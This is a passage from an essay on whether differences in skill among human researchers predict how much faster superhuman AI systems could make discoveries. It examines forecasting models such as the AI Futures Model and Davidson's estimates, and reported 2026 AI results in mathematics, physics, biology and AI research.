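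The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction. The estimate assumes that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates came from changes in who went to college and into research. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, such as the superstar effect, the true decline in ability was smaller. The model also assumes that the most able people always go to college first. In 1960 many talented women and poor students could not go, and admitting them later would have raised the average. Earnings are also a doubtful measure of research skill, for the same reasons that pay at AI companies is.

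### Whether weaker entrants can reconcile the evidence

A very unequal distribution of skill could in principle explain why so many additional researchers have achieved so little. If a small elite makes most of the discoveries and was already in research in 1960, the researchers added since then would contribute few discoveries. The evidence of falling productivity would then be consistent with the argument from star scientists.

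A simple calculation can test this. Suppose that research takes the most skilled people in the workforce, first the top 0.6 percent and later the top 1.4 percent. The fall in average skill depends on the shape of the distribution in the whole workforce:

| Distribution of research skill | Fall in average skill of researchers |
|---|---|
| Log-normal, s = 0.75 | 19% |
| Log-normal, s = 1.3 | 30% |
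| Power law, a = 2 | 35% |
| Power law, a = 1.6 | 41% |

A heavier tail produces a larger fall in average skill because the newcomers are further behind the existing researchers. But even in the last row, sixfold growth in the number of researchers means 3.5 times as much total research skill, and the economy did not grow any faster. The share of researchers in the workforce rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent, so the average would fall by 57 percent if the newcomers contributed nothing. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of a 49 percent fall is already close to that, and it implies that total research ability is still about three times as high as in 1960. The workforce also grew about two and a half times, so the number of exceptionally able people should have grown too.

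Unequal skill can therefore explain part of the decline in research productivity, but ideas must also have become harder to find, or harder to turn into growth. Ekerdt and Wu's result doesn't require extreme differences between working researchers. In their model, the spread of ability among researchers is about 1.8 in 1960 and 2.1 in 2017, similar to the spreads in paper output among established scientists. The spread in the whole population is much larger, about 3.8, but most people never become researchers.

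A university that doubles its staff has to hire people it would previously have rejected. An AI company that expands its research by running more copies of an AI system would avoid this problem, because every copy is as skilled as the first. The copies might still duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than human researchers do, because they would tend to have the same ideas.

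## Forecasts that extend the human spread to superhuman AI

Human data stop at the best human, so anyone who forecasts what a more skilled AI system would discover has to assume how the curve continues. Forecasters who make this assumption explicit are mostly interested in AI research, because AI systems that are good at it could help build better ones.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, describes the most detailed attempt in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its model follows two skills, coding and research taste. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste lets it learn more from each one:

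research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput also depends on scarce computing power, so faster coding helps less and less, but doubling research taste always doubles research effort. *TastyBench*, a project on measuring research taste in language models, likewise treats taste as a multiplier on computing power.

In the model, taste among human researchers is log-normal. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. This spread is much narrower than the one in the survey of professors by Bertolotti and colleagues, where people one standard deviation apart differed by a factor of 3.7.

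Above the best human, the model keeps the same factor per standard deviation. In the model, a superintelligent AI researcher is one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. Such a system is about nine standard deviations above the median, and its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50. The model also caps taste, which lowers this figure but has little effect near the human range.

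Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote a summary of the model and said he had no idea whether a system that far above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied with a survey of 12 people. They used the answers to calculate how fast taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, then divided this by the rate between the median and the top. The ratio is 1 if taste grows by a constant factor per standard deviation. The median ratio was 1.01 when "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100.

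One of the developers advised readers to take this with "a huge grain of salt". The sample is small, and the two stretches overlap, which keeps the ratio close to 1. If the logarithm of taste rose 50 percent faster above the 90th percentile than below it, the ratio for a group of 1,000 would still be less than 1.2. The survey also recorded opinions about human researchers, so even a perfectly straight line would not show that the trend continues beyond the human range.

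Like an IQ point, a standard deviation of taste has no natural meaning above the human range. The model's developers define it there using effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in software. They looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various tasks as effective compute grew, then assumed that the same growth would keep adding the same number of standard deviations. The forecast of superhuman taste therefore assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep multiplying taste by the same factor, which data on human scientists' careers cannot test.

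Kwa also questioned how the model combines the taste of many researchers. The model averages taste across a company, with AI systems replacing any humans whose taste is worse. But the best researchers often choose the direction for everyone else. Suppose a company has 999 researchers with a taste of 1 and one with a taste of 3.7. The average is barely above 1, but if the best researcher picks all the experiments, the company already has an effective taste of 3.7. AI systems that only matched the best human would then add much less than the model implies.

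### When better taste alone would speed up progress

More skilled AI systems can develop better AI software, which makes the next systems more skilled. But ideas also get harder to find. The idea production function shows which effect wins. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and T the taste of the AI researchers, so that

growth rate of A = θ × T^λ × A^(−β).

If taste doubles m times each time A doubles, T is proportional to A^m, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β). Progress speeds up on its own only if λm is greater than β. The AI Futures Model applies diminishing returns of this kind only to extra coding labour. For taste, λ is 1, so the condition is m > β. The developers call this acceleration a "taste-only singularity".

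Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. In the model's central case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before, and better taste alone doesn't produce an acceleration. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent of simulations, they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast by some of the same people. There, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the one before. At that pace, any number of doublings would take no more than about 3.3 times as long as the first, so taste would soon reach whatever limit exists.

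The condition is stricter if taste also has diminishing returns. With λ at 0.8, m would have to exceed 0.39. The condition also applies only to fields whose discoveries improve the researchers. A better cancer drug doesn't make anyone better at finding drugs, so m is close to zero in medicine. A gain in skill there brings a lasting lead but no growing acceleration.

Small changes in the assumed human spread can reverse the result. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published new estimates, which Eli Lifland had raised after seeing unpublished tests of AI models' research taste. By the model's equations, m is proportional to the rate at which AI systems gain taste, which the forecasters call the taste slope, and to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and the median human. If β stays at 0.315, the estimates have these consequences:

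| Forecaster | Best human's taste, relative to the median | Taste slope | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 8% shorter |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 | 11% shorter |

These people work together and have seen much of the same evidence, but their estimates fall on both sides of the line. The same update made the model's forecasts somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI system before benefiting from better software.

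Progress can be very fast without a taste-only singularity. Computing power keeps growing in the model and coding becomes automated, so the median simulation takes only five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence. Kwa's simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. When AI does 99 percent of the tasks in AI research, humans can concentrate on the remaining 1 percent, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. Most of Kwa's simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the present research output by 2035. The spread among human researchers therefore matters more for what happens once AI systems pass the best humans than for whether AI research speeds up. Kwa notes that superhuman taste could make that later stage faster than his model predicts.

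Events in 2026 went faster than the AI Futures Model had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent. They now expect AI systems to match the best human researchers during 2027.

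This tests the model below the level of the best human, because in the simulations that fit METR's estimate, AI systems typically had only the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to the speed-up, in which case AI systems' skill accounts for less of it.

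### Counting skill as extra researchers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden instead convert each gain in skill into the number of extra researchers who would speed up progress by the same amount.

In Davidson's example of the method, raising everyone's skill by one standard deviation is worth as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect. Someone who makes progress ten times as fast as the average researcher would then be 5.7 standard deviations above average and count as about 500 average researchers.

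Davidson accepts that no number of average researchers could replace such a genius. His model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that skill and number of researchers are interchangeable and that adding researchers keeps helping no matter how many there already are. He hopes the errors roughly cancel. They cancel if each standard deviation of skill keeps multiplying the speed of progress by 1.5, so the method depends on the same constant factor as the AI Futures Model.

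Davidson's central estimates imply that AI systems trained with ten times the effective compute would make research progress four times as fast. To check this figure, he combined two other estimates to calculate how much faster research becomes with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The first came from a survey for AI 2027 that asked researchers at AI companies how much faster their work would go if top experts replaced ordinary researchers. The second was AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one.

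Davidson first got a factor of 1.5, but a reader pointed out that he had used the wrong figure from the survey. Replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers would make research 2.5 times as fast, but the actual staff already includes some top researchers. Replacing a staff made up entirely of median researchers would make it 6.25 times as fast. The larger figure is the right one for AI systems, because all copies of a system improve together. Since 6.25 is the square of 2.5, the correction roughly squares Davidson's result, raising it to 2.2.

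That is still well below four, and the gap grows with extrapolation. Three tenfold increases in effective compute would make research 64 times as fast at Davidson's original rate, but only 11 times as fast at the rate from the survey. Davidson said he might have given too much weight to gains in skill. The reader thought four was still within the range of reasonable uncertainty. Some of the gap may exist because Greenblatt's estimate assumes that part of the extra effective compute goes into running more copies or running them faster.

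Both forecasts rest on what researchers believe about other researchers. The respondents have seen good and bad colleagues at work, which gives their estimates an advantage over a count of papers. But they judge colleagues partly by results, so they may mistake some of the luck behind a successful project for taste. They may also underrate the best researchers if those researchers' ideas look obvious afterwards.

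### Ideas within reach

A constant factor per standard deviation does not account for what other researchers have already found. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty model AI research as apple picking, with ideas as the apples. In Epoch AI's description of the model, researchers search independently, and each additional unit of effort finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered. The value of another researcher of the same quality therefore falls exponentially as more are added.

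Suppose that 100 ideas are within reach of an ordinary researcher, and that each new researcher finds a tenth of the remaining ideas within their reach. The first researcher finds ten ideas, the second finds nine, and after thirty researchers only about four are left. A more able researcher can reach 200 ideas, including those 100. If she had come first, she would have found 20, twice as many as an ordinary researcher. Coming after the thirty others, she finds about 10.4, while another ordinary researcher would find about 0.4. Her advantage over an ordinary researcher has grown from 2 times to about 25 times, although neither one's ability has changed.

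An AI system slightly better than any human could find all the ideas just beyond human reach, which nobody has touched. Differences among humans would understate its advantage, because most of the ideas the best human scientists can reach are also within reach of others who are almost as good. The advantage would not last as more systems of the same ability searched for these ideas. After ten had done so, the next would find fewer than four, and further progress would need a more capable system.

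The example depends on how many ideas lie just out of reach, which nobody knows. It also treats ability as a single height, but researchers with unusual combinations of skills may reach branches that others cannot. Humans may therefore leave fewer ideas untouched than a single ranking of ability would suggest.

In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model the economics of AI that can create new knowledge. In their model, ordinary knowledge workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, to questions close to those with known answers. Geniuses can find new answers, but this gets harder the further a question is from what is already known. When geniuses are scarce, they should work mostly at the boundaries of a field instead of filling gaps between known answers. If AI geniuses become plentiful but are not quite as good as human ones, human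 geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage is greatest.

This separates the benefit of having more geniuses from that of having better ones. AI systems as good as today's best scientists could answer a vast number of questions that no genius has had time for. The value of superhuman skill depends on the distant questions, and on how quickly the work needed to answer them grows with distance. If a small increase in distance means ten times as much work for humans, a system whose work grows more slowly could answer questions that would take more human geniuses than anyone could afford to employ.

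### Six standard deviations beyond the best human

The human evidence supports a wide range of predictions. Take a system six standard deviations above a researcher who is already three above the median, and assume that each further step multiplies output by the same factor. With s = 1.3, as in the survey of professors, and all of the spread due to skill, the system produces e^(1.3 × 6), or about 2,400 times as much as the best human. If skill has a correlation of only 0.3 with log output, the factor is e^(0.3 × 1.3 × 6), or about 10. Other estimates fall between the two, except for one that includes an upper limit:

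| Basis for the extrapolation | Factor per standard deviation | Output compared with the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of professors, all of the spread due to skill | 3.67 | 2,400 times |
| Physicists' career citations | 2.3 | 150 times |
| Papers by established scientists | 1.8 | 34 times |
| AI Futures Model, before its limit on taste | 1.55 | 14 times |
| Survey of professors, with r = 0.3 | 1.48 | 10 times |
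| Zener's three factors with upper limits | not constant | at most 1.2 times |

The last row is so low because, in Zener's model, one researcher in a thousand already produces more than 80 percent of the maximum. The AI Futures Model is also near the bottom of the table. It forecasts very rapid progress because it combines a modest return to taste with automated coding, more computing power and AI systems that keep improving, not because it treats the whole spread in human output as skill.

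A slight bend in the curve changes the forecast as much as the choice of row does. With r = 0.3, the gain over the best human falls from 10 times to about 3 times if each further standard deviation adds 20 percent less to log output than the one before, and rises to about 100 times if each adds 20 percent more. No sample of human scientists gives estimates precise enough to detect a bend this small, so forecasters must rely on more general arguments.

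### Reasons to expect steeper returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from evolution that returns to better minds were not falling sharply on the way to the human level. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans have built spacecraft. Successive improvements in our ancestors' brains also did not take longer and longer to evolve. Yudkowsky sees no reason for returns to start falling exactly at the human level.

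The chimpanzee comparison may mostly reflect the effect of language and culture. A human raised without other people would not invent much, and our species had large brains long before it had science. If the decisive change was the ability to pass on knowledge, it happened once, and a further increase in intelligence need not have a comparable effect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano adds in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. A species can improve very quickly at something once selection favours it, but AI companies are already trying hard to make their systems useful.

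*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* uses differences between scientists instead. The very best researchers may have ten times the research taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small physical differences matter this much, a somewhat larger change in a mind's design could matter far more. The essay also reports no sign of an upper limit, since the distribution of taste has a long tail and doesn't bunch up at the top.

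A tenfold difference between the 90th percentile and the best researcher in a thousand roughly matches the survey of professors if skill accounts for the entire adjusted spread. In the AI Futures Model, the difference is only about 2.2-fold. A long tail in output is also poor evidence that skill has no limit, because luck and cumulative advantage can produce one too.

The argument from small physical differences is harder to dismiss, because no human has the best version of every trait. If skills multiply, as in Shockley's model, a system that only matched the best human specialist at every step would surpass any individual. This avoids assuming that AI will have skills humans lack, which is the most doubtful part of the extrapolation.

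AI systems may also be able to acquire taste in a way that people can't. A reply to the essay suggests training them to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small. A human researcher sees far fewer in a lifetime and often has to wait months to learn whether a guess was right. A system trained this way could skip experiments whose results it could already predict and run only those likely to teach it something.

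In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei observes that a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that discovery depends on skill rather than random search. He also thinks many discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

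Repeated success could also come from better laboratories or cumulative advantage, and career records only partly rule these out. The delay over CRISPR is more informative, because it suggests that a researcher with better judgement could have sped up the field by years with existing knowledge. But hindsight makes the clue look more obvious than it was. A biologist in the 1980s would have had to pick it out from thousands of unexplained observations, most of which did not lead to a revolutionary tool.

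### Reasons to expect flatter returns

Amodei does not expect unlimited gains, even from AI systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He lists several things that limit the marginal returns to intelligence:

- Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, however clever the experimenter is.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
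- Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration. That is similar to the lowest of the constant-factor extrapolations, though he assumes millions of copies of the system as well as greater skill. He also thinks the limits loosen with time, because intelligent systems can find ways around them. For example, a better researcher may design a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

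In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asks how much room for improvement tasks have. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can only draw against a competent adult. Grace also points out that more intelligent people do not in practice have overwhelming advantages over others, and that humanity's success depends more on shared knowledge than on individual brilliance. Her examples concern power and success in general, where charm, money and luck also matter. Ability has a stronger effect in mathematics, as the records of Olympiad contestants show, and AI systems can also draw on shared knowledge.

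The room for improvement in choosing experiments may be smaller than the forecasts assume. In Epoch AI's example, an excellent researcher gains insights from three of ten large experiments, so even a perfect judge could gain insights from at most 3.3 times as many. To reach the 14-fold advantage over the best human in the AI Futures Model, a system would also have to devise experiments that are much more informative than the ones humans think of. This is a different ability from avoiding failures, but it may well be possible, since a good experiment can settle a question that a hundred poor ones leave open.

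Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is a misleading model for most work. They doubt that AI could forecast elections and other political events much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools. In their view, the unpredictability of these events limits any forecaster.

Research taste is partly forecasting skill, because choosing an experiment involves predicting what it will reveal. Superhuman taste would add little if experiments were as unpredictable as elections, but elections are rare and no two are alike, whereas an AI company can run thousands of small, controlled experiments a day and learn from every mistake. The argument that unpredictability limits the value of taste is stronger for fields such as nutrition or economics, where controlled experiments are expensive and the results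 are often ambiguous.

Research taste may also become outdated. A reader of the AI Futures Model's description proposed treating taste as a stock of rules of thumb that researchers learn from past experiments. As a field takes up unfamiliar problems, the old rules apply less well, and only new experiments can replace them. A system with superhuman taste would then have to keep running experiments to maintain its advantage, so a shortage of computing power or laboratory space would slow its gains in skill as well as its discoveries. The size of this effect depends on how far lessons from one kind of problem carry over to the next, which may differ greatly between fields.

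The same difficulty applies to moving from AI research to other subjects. The AI Futures Model places AI systems that outperform experts at nearly all mental work further along the same path as systems that excel at AI research. According to Tadepalli, people who expect slower progress usually dispute this step, because skill in other fields may require data available only from those fields. An AI system can test an idea about AI software on the computers where it already runs, but it would need the results of many patient trials, each taking years, to develop taste in drug discovery.

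## What AI systems doing research have shown

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including one that was 167 years old. These results are direct evidence about research that no human had managed to do, so forecasters no longer have to rely only on curves fitted to data on human researchers.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from skill, because an AI company can run many copies of a system and let them try repeatedly. A system with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. A mathematician who is thirty times as likely to succeed at each attempt, but has time for only three in a career, has a 66 percent chance.

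Solving a problem also shows little about how far the solver's skill exceeded what the problem required. Someone just above the necessary level can prove a result that people just below it had failed to prove for 167 years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function equals zero. The answer determines how closely the number of primes below any given size follows a simple formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

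The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within about a day. They checked that the theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

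Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has √X links, or a thousand for the primes up to a million.

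Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that there were tens of others like it. He also said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is the best available evidence that an AI system thought better than an expert about a hard research problem, though it comes from one person, who works for the company that makes Claude.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues that Claude could not have found the proof by itself. He points out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. An earlier attempt seems to support him. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed, although it found a new result about the zeta function. But Alpöge's guidance may not be the only reason the later attempt succeeded.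 His timeline of the advances that led to the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026, and Claude may also have improved between the two attempts.

If choosing an approach and carrying it out multiply together, like the factors in Shockley's model, the credit can't be divided into definite shares between the two partners. The scarcity of Alpöge's contribution matters more for a forecast. If every proof of this kind needs someone of his ability, the supply of such people will limit progress however good AI systems become at the rest of the work. That limit disappears if later systems can choose the approach themselves.

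Speed and computing power were clearly necessary for at least part of the work. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Someone who wrote 100 lines every working day would need almost 700 years to write that much. But a human mathematician with the same ideas might have found a shorter proof, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used. Without that figure, nobody can say how many failed attempts came before the successful one.

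Almost no one expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still predicted 2035 a week before the announcement. The surprise makes this result more informative than most earlier ones. If an AI system solves 50 famous problems out of 1,000, they may be the 50 that suit it best. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that this doubt does not apply here, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

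The proof may have sped up mathematics less than the 167 years of failed attempts before it would suggest. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a 940-page draft of a different proof, which he says still has problems. If he can fix them, Alpöge and Claude were perhaps a year or two ahead of him.

### A run of other proofs

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known question about distances between points. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, and a month later it published 706 significant results at once. The apple-picking model predicts such a burst, followed by a decline unless the systems keep improving. They have been improving too quickly for anyone to check whether the decline would happen.

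The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) needed only 88 hours to produce a proof, but human researchers had already done preparatory work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were already working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. The 88 hours therefore show how fast the agents finished the work, but not how long the field would have waited without them.

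The gap was even shorter in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs show that no method can quickly calculate the permanent of a large table of numbers, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the companies published within hours of each other. Either company alone therefore sped up the discovery by a few hours, although AI as a whole may have sped it up by decades. Leading AI systems now seem interchangeable, much like the competing discoverers on Merton's lists.

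On 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space that continuously matches a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. A continuous match allows stretching and bending without tearing. A smooth match must also have no sharp changes in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is not, because it has a vertical tangent at zero.

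The conjecture is that every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. To disprove it, the model had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously and show that none of the infinitely many possible matches is smooth. It did this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. The main paper and the Lean proof use different invariants, so the model found two ways to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not cover.

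Two different arguments for the same conclusion suggest understanding of the subject more than luck. But a company with enough computing power could also find two arguments by running many searches, and OpenAI has not said how many its model ran.

### A breakthrough that saves one step in a hundred

A discovery's importance to specialists may be a poor guide to its practical value. An example is the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The related all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method for it takes about n³ steps. For decades, computer scientists assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

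Claude found a method that refutes both hypotheses. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams present it with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The number of steps thus falls by a factor of n^0.0008 for 3SUM and n^0.0005 for shortest paths:

| Size of the problem (n) | Steps saved, 3SUM | Steps saved, shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
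| 1 billion | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 14% | 9% |

Even these savings depend on each step of the new method taking no longer than a step of the old one. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method cut the work for 3SUM in half. The result would count as one of the greatest achievements in its field if skill were measured by theorems, but as almost nothing if it were measured by computing time. Later methods may save more, now that researchers know the exponents can fall.

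*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) traces a central part of Claude's method to techniques for multiplying tables of numbers that Schönhage published in 1981 and Coppersmith in 1982. The main ingredients had therefore been available for more than forty years. An AI system might have found the combination through better judgement, or through ordinary judgement if it could test thousands of ideas that experts thought hopeless with little effort. It also wouldn't face the career risk that stops most people from spending a year on a result that most of their colleagues consider impossible.

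Human researchers caught up within about six weeks of the first paper. By 17 November, Chan and colleagues had a different method for 3SUM and had extended it to related problems with larger odd numbers of terms.

### Solved problems as a measure of understanding

In September 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems. It argues that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that the race for solutions harms the field.

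This is a new form of an old difficulty with counting output. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expected a proof to require new mathematics that they could use elsewhere, as Tao said in an interview that Williams quotes. When humans had to find every proof, solving the problem and gaining the insight nearly always went together, so credit for the solution was a fair measure of both, but an AI system can produce the solution without the insight.

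So far the proof has produced far more certainty than insight. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take 50 years. But the quick follow-up to the 3SUM result shows that people can sometimes learn from an AI discovery within weeks.

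The objection matters for the speed of research only if further progress depends on human understanding. If it does, explaining proofs becomes the bottleneck in Benjamin Jones's model, and faster proofs help little. But AI systems may be able to build on each other's results without waiting for people. Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from the OpenAI result to the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician took part at every stage, but the work did not have to wait for a textbook explaining the earlier results.

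### Physics and biology

There is less evidence of AI thinking beyond the human range in the sciences outside mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) consists of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. It also found errors in the human solutions, which had led graders to mark several of its correct answers wrong at first.

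A researcher with access to such a system can do calculations in an afternoon that once took a year. This saves an enormous amount of time and money, but the test can't measure skill beyond that of experts, who chose the problems and can already solve all of them. Like a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, 49 out of 50 doesn't show how much harder a problem the system could have solved, or whether it would have thought of a calculation worth doing.

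In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. If every agent worked the whole time, together they worked about 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does in the cell, and finding out requires laboratory experiments that more agents cannot speed up.

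Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which had shared that work with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. Even if the agents made the discovery entirely on their own, a human team had already made it, so the result is evidence of fast searching but not of an ability that biologists lack.

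### AI systems in AI research

As in mathematics, a computer can score many results in AI research within minutes or hours. METR measures progress there by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

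An AI system can reach a longer time horizon without having better ideas, because long tasks require many steps in a row and a system that makes fewer mistakes will finish more of them. If a system completes each hour of work without a fatal mistake 90 percent of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 6.6 hours. At 97.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 27 hours. Greater care alone can therefore quadruple the time horizon. Such care is a research skill, but most good human researchers already have it.

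Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Under Benjamin Jones's formula for strong bottlenecks, if machines were infinitely good at 26 percent of research, measured by spending, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (1/0.74²).

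That is close to the factor of 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred for the same company, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Claude is not infinitely good at the work it leads, and it also helps with work that people lead. We also can't use its share of the work to separate skill from cost, because managers would hand over just as many tasks to a system that did them no better than their staff but at a hundredth of the cost.

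### Measured research taste

AI systems' weakest results so far concern research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

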